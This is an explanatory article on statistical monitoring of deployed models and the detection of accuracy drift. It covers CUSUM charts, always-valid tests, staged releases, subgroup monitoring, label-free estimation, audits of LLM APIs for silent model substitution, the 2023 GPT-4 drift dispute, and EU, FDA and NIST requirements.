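Here Sₜ is today's error rate, μ₀ is the normal one, and δ is the rise worth detecting, in this case 2 points. The total changes each day by the error rate minus 21 points, but it can't fall below zero. If the error rates on four days are 22%, 25%, 19% and 24%, the total goes to 1, 5, 3 and 6. While the model is unchanged, the total tends to fall back towards zero. After a 2-point loss, it rises by an average of 1 point a day until it crosses a threshold.

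With a threshold of 10 points, standard approximations give these results:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in finding a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 20 days | 4 days |
| Stricter daily test | 930 days | 52 days |
| CUSUM | 930 days | 10 days |

In those ten days the model makes about 80 more errors than usual. Lowering the threshold to 8 points would shorten the delay to about eight days, but false alarms would come every 340 days. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which uses the same chart for models in radio networks, proves that the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold. A modest increase in delay therefore removes most false alarms. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes.

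An always-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks at the results. It works like a bet that the model has got worse. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 (0.22/0.20) after every error and by 0.975 (0.78/0.80) after every right answer. If the error rate is still 20%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 1. A fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake, so the tester raises the alarm at 20. If the error rate has risen to 22%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 2,500 cases, or six days.

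The bet's six-day detection time, compared with ten for the CUSUM, assumes that the loss was already there when the bet began. If accuracy holds steady for 100 days, the stake shrinks to almost nothing, and a loss that starts on day 101 would take roughly another 100 days to detect. Monitors for long-running models therefore restart the bet regularly, which brings back occasional false alarms.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tested for changes in a language model that grades another model's answers, which is a common arrangement. In runs where nothing had changed, the kind of rolling test that the paper calls the industry default raised false alarms 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 3% for an always-valid test.

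But the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, usually that an unchanged model's cases behave like independent draws. Real cases are often related, as when one storm disrupts a week of delivery forecasts. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested always-valid detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The automatic response to the alarms then caused harm as well. The paper advises developers to publish how often their alarm fires on clean data, a simple test that any team can run before relying on an alarm.

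A team must also decide what counts as a decline. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential test that flags changes in the data only if they raise a chosen measure of harm. In lending, a recession raises defaults on all loans without making the model worse at ranking them. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks whether they fell on riskier-rated loans as strongly as the model predicted. The lender still needs a separate check on the overall level of defaults.

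### Releasing an update to a few users first

When a company replaces a model, it can give the new version to a small share of users and compare the two groups before releasing it more widely. This limits the damage from a serious fault and usually reveals it quickly. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, about 25 labelled cases from the new version are enough to detect the loss with 80% power.

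Small losses are another matter. Suppose the company gets 10,000 labelled cases a day in total, the old version is 80% accurate, and the company runs one test at the end of the trial:

| Share of users with the new version | Time to detect a 2-point loss | Time to detect a half-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 days | 400 days |
| 5% | 5 days | 83 days |
| 50% | 1 day | 16 days |

Few companies keep a release at 1% for 25 days, so when they widen it they usually know only that nothing has gone badly wrong. Detecting a decline often takes longer than these estimates, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. It takes longest for subgroups, since a group that supplies 5% of cases contributes only five cases a day to a 1% release.

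A company can instead run the new version in the background on a copy of real requests, without showing users its answers. A paired comparison of the two versions then needs about 1,550 labelled cases to find a 2-point loss, if the flip rate is 10%. Running both versions uses extra computing power, and it can't show how people would react to the new answers or how a long conversation would develop from them.

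### Watching subgroups separately

In the earlier example, the company has 400 labelled cases a day. If 20 of them come from one subgroup and the model loses 20 points of accuracy on that group, its overall accuracy falls by 1 point. A CUSUM chart tuned to that 1-point loss takes about 30 days to detect it. A chart that follows only the subgroup takes about three days, with false alarms equally rare. But each chart produces its own false alarms, so a company with 50 independent charts would get a false alarm about every 19 days.

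In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2025), Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues monitored far more groups than that. Their method, DriftInspector, lists every combination of attributes shared by at least 1% of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. In the census dataset Adult, it found 192,099 overlapping subgroups. DriftInspector compares each group's accuracy in a recent window of cases with its accuracy in a reference window, and divides the difference by its estimated standard error. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any group.

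With a threshold of 5, each check of the census groups would produce about 0.1 false alarms on average, compared with about 9,600 at the usual 1.96.

To test the method, the researchers damaged the data for one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. In the census data they flipped true labels, and in CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, they blurred the images. They compared DriftInspector with seven methods that follow only overall performance. DDM had the highest overall accuracy of the seven on both datasets:

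| | Census: false alarms | Census: missed changes | Faces: false alarms | Faces: missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, overall accuracy only | 1.8% | 25.3% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| DriftInspector | 1.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 1.8% |

Nearly all of the advantage came from small subgroups. When the affected group made up at least 10% of the data, most methods found the change.

The results are good evidence that monitoring subgroups reveals large local losses that don't show in an average, but weaker evidence that it reveals small ones. Each window in the census experiment held about 4,000 cases, so a group at the 1% minimum size had about 40. If the model was 90% accurate on such a group, its accuracy there would have to fall by about 45 percentage points to trigger the alarm. The artificial changes were also cleaner than most real ones, and the method needs true labels for recent cases.

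An alarm also doesn't clearly identify one group. In one experiment, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with wavy hair, lipstick and big lips. DriftInspector ranked that group 17th, behind others that were mostly narrower versions of it. A person could probably work out what the groups have in common, but would have to read much of the list. Giobergia and colleagues name detection without labels as future work.

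### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many models report a confidence with each answer. If the confidence is calibrated, accuracy can be estimated without labels, because a model that is on average 85% confident is right 85% of the time. But neural networks are often overconfident, and Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a simple adjustment in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Using labelled data from before launch, the tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 80% accurate and 80% of cases have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 72% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

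This works when the model's confidence falls about as much as its accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without some assumption about how the data changed.

The flu model described earlier shows what happens when the assumption fails. At launch it is right for 80% of patients with both a fever and a cough and 90% of the others. Suppose it reports exactly those confidences, and a separate alarm goes off when the share of patients with both symptoms changes:

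| | Patients with both symptoms | True accuracy | Estimate from confidence | Input alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 88% | 88% | No |
| Summer: fewer patients with both symptoms | 5% | 89.5% | 89.5% | Yes |
| Winter: more patients with both symptoms | 50% | 85% | 85% | Yes |
| Another virus causes the same symptoms | 20% | 80% | 88% | No |
| Winter and the other virus | 50% | 65% | 85% | Yes |

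The input alarm goes off in summer, when the model has become slightly more accurate, but not when a new virus lowers its accuracy by 8 points. The estimate from confidence is exactly right when only the mix of patients changes, but it doesn't detect the loss from the virus, because the virus changes neither the symptoms nor the model's confidence. When the mix changes and the virus spreads at the same time, the estimated loss is 3 points and the actual loss is 23.

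Input alarms also become too sensitive on a busy service. With 100,000 patients a day, a rise from 20% to 20.5% in the share of patients with both symptoms would be highly statistically significant, although it would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Input alarms are a poor measure of harm, but they are still useful for finding broken data, such as an age field that suddenly contains only zeros.

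Newer methods aim to track errors more directly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that tracks the share of new cases exceeding a threshold meant to indicate a likely error, and raises an alarm if that share grows significantly. This should avoid alarms over harmless changes in the inputs. But the method estimates errors from old data, so it can't account for something new, such as a new virus.

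A small supply of fresh labels fixes much of this. Suppose an automatic grader marks 10% of 10,000 recent answers as wrong. Experts then check 200 of those answers and find 14% wrong, while the grader had marked 10% of the same 200 as wrong. Adding the 4-point difference corrects the overall estimate to 14%. If the grader and the experts disagree on 6% of the answers, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 points from the experts' labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the grader would take about 400 expert labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of correction to continuous monitoring, with a limit on false alarms. Because the experts label recent cases, this method can detect a change in the relation between cases and correct answers, unlike an estimate from confidence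 alone.

Teams sometimes find faults by comparing signals that different people watch. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that had to answer within 150 milliseconds. When traffic was heavy, it skipped part of its input data and used a simpler model to stay within the limit. Response times and error rates looked fine. Engineers found the problem only when they compared the busy periods with how often people overrode the system's decisions. The account comes from one engineer and names no company, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

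### Testing someone else's model

A customer who uses a language model through a programming interface (API) can't see its weights or settings. To save money, the provider might quantize the model or answer some requests with a cheaper one. The customer can check whether the answers still come from the same distribution without knowing which answers are right.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. Their test compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matching characters or tokens. If the two sources are the same, an API answer should match a trusted answer about as well as two trusted answers match each other. The tester can get a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sources.

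With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. The researchers had set each test's false-positive rate at 1%, so chance can hardly explain 11 flags. A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse, though, because on programming tasks the measured distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

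Later studies found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is the false alarm rate of a test at the 5% level. Two unaltered installations of the same model could also differ noticeably because they ran on different software.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using another model for only some of the answers, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore avoids specially constructed questions. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test gets one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores them all with the local copy and ranks the API's answer among the others. If the two models are the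 same, every rank is equally likely.

Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both earlier tests to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. The study's own test first finds the temperature that best fits the batch of answers, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. Its median power was 99% across 16 combinations of substitute and setting. But in one combination the power was zero even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders could not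 use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller with the official service. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows and, in simulations, detected 95% of resellers that substituted as few as 15% of answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers, and 11 of their 24 endpoints failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers mostly hide who runs them, so the result is not evidence about official services.

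### Watching for change over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed since last week can find out very cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its first output token. These fluctuate slightly, but their average shifts when the weights change, even after one step of further training. They followed 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nearly all affected open-weight models. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

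*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without seeing its token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned. The method uses short inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model alternates between them unpredictably even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token each time. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, three requests give the same token 25% of the time, and this happens for all five test inputs about once in 1,000 tests. In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes: requests for a model with 7 billion parameters had started going to a different model with 14 billion.

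These methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change made it better or worse. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, may well have been better. The methods are most useful for telling a customer when to pay for a proper accuracy test, since testing accuracy all the time is expensive. DailyBench, a public tracker, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

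| Method | Published result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: compare answers | 77.4% median power | under $1 per audit |
| *API-TAIL*: count surprising answers | 99% median power against 10% substitution | under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |
| Chauvin and colleagues: token probabilities | AUC of 0.92 for small changes | $0.14 a year, checking hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues: tied tokens | AUC of 0.90 for small changes | $2.20 a year, checking hourly |

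The two yearly figures use the prices of GPT-4.1.

Trackers that do measure ability have low statistical power. Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, which would cost roughly $100 to $150 at API prices with Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate must change by about 13.8 points for one day's results to count as significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 over about a month (1,400 tasks). A real loss the size of the threshold would be significant only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 20 points in a day's results or 3.3 in a month's. Such a tracker could therefore have detected a very bad week of Claude Code in 2026, but would have been unlikely to detect the 3% drop from the length limit, which lasted four days.

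AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes running seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. That makes 294 attempts a day, which averages out much of the randomness in the model's answers. But each round has only seven tasks, so the tests could easily miss a decline on other kinds of work.

### Had ChatGPT got worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over such measurements began in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, while the June version did so only 2.4% of the time. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged its model.

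However, every number in the test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could produce this collapse just by changing its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime". When Chen and colleagues added as many non-prime numbers, accuracy still fell between versions, from 84% to 51%. That is a large drop, to about the level of a coin toss, so the change of guess doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might have restored some of the lost accuracy.

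The programming result owed even more to a change in behaviour. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to surround its code with formatting marks that display well in a chat window but are not valid code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed. With only 50 problems, chance could account for much of that apparent gain over March, but there was no sign of lost ability.

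Both sides had a point. A company whose software ran the model's output directly would have seen most of its requests fail overnight, whether or not the model could still program, but someone choosing a model for new work would care a great deal about that ability. A tester can distinguish formatting failures from a loss of programming ability by scoring the raw output, then scoring it again after correcting the format and trying other prompts. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the two versions were openly different and that developers could choose between them.

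### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime (Article 72). Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and tell the provider about risks (Article 26). If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops (Article 15). This rule doesn't cover most shopping or music recommenders, because they are generally not high-risk.

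These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They include tracking and reporting serious incidents, but a two-point loss of accuracy would rarely count as one.

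The Act requires results by subgroup mainly in the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The provider must document a system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is intended to be used, and must keep that documentation up to date. Article 72 doesn't mention subgroups or specify how large a decline a monitoring system should be able to detect. A provider could check average accuracy every week but recheck accuracy for each group only rarely.

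In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which is not binding, also recommends that makers report performance by subgroup and plan how to monitor performance after launch. Makers can get advance approval for planned updates by describing how they will test each one.

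The National Institute of Standards and Technology isn't a regulator, and its 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI imposes no duties. Even a legal duty to monitor wouldn't by itself fix the shortage of reference data discussed in the institute's workshops. A hospital required to report accuracy for each patient group would still need to record which group each patient belongs to and get true labels for enough patients in each group.
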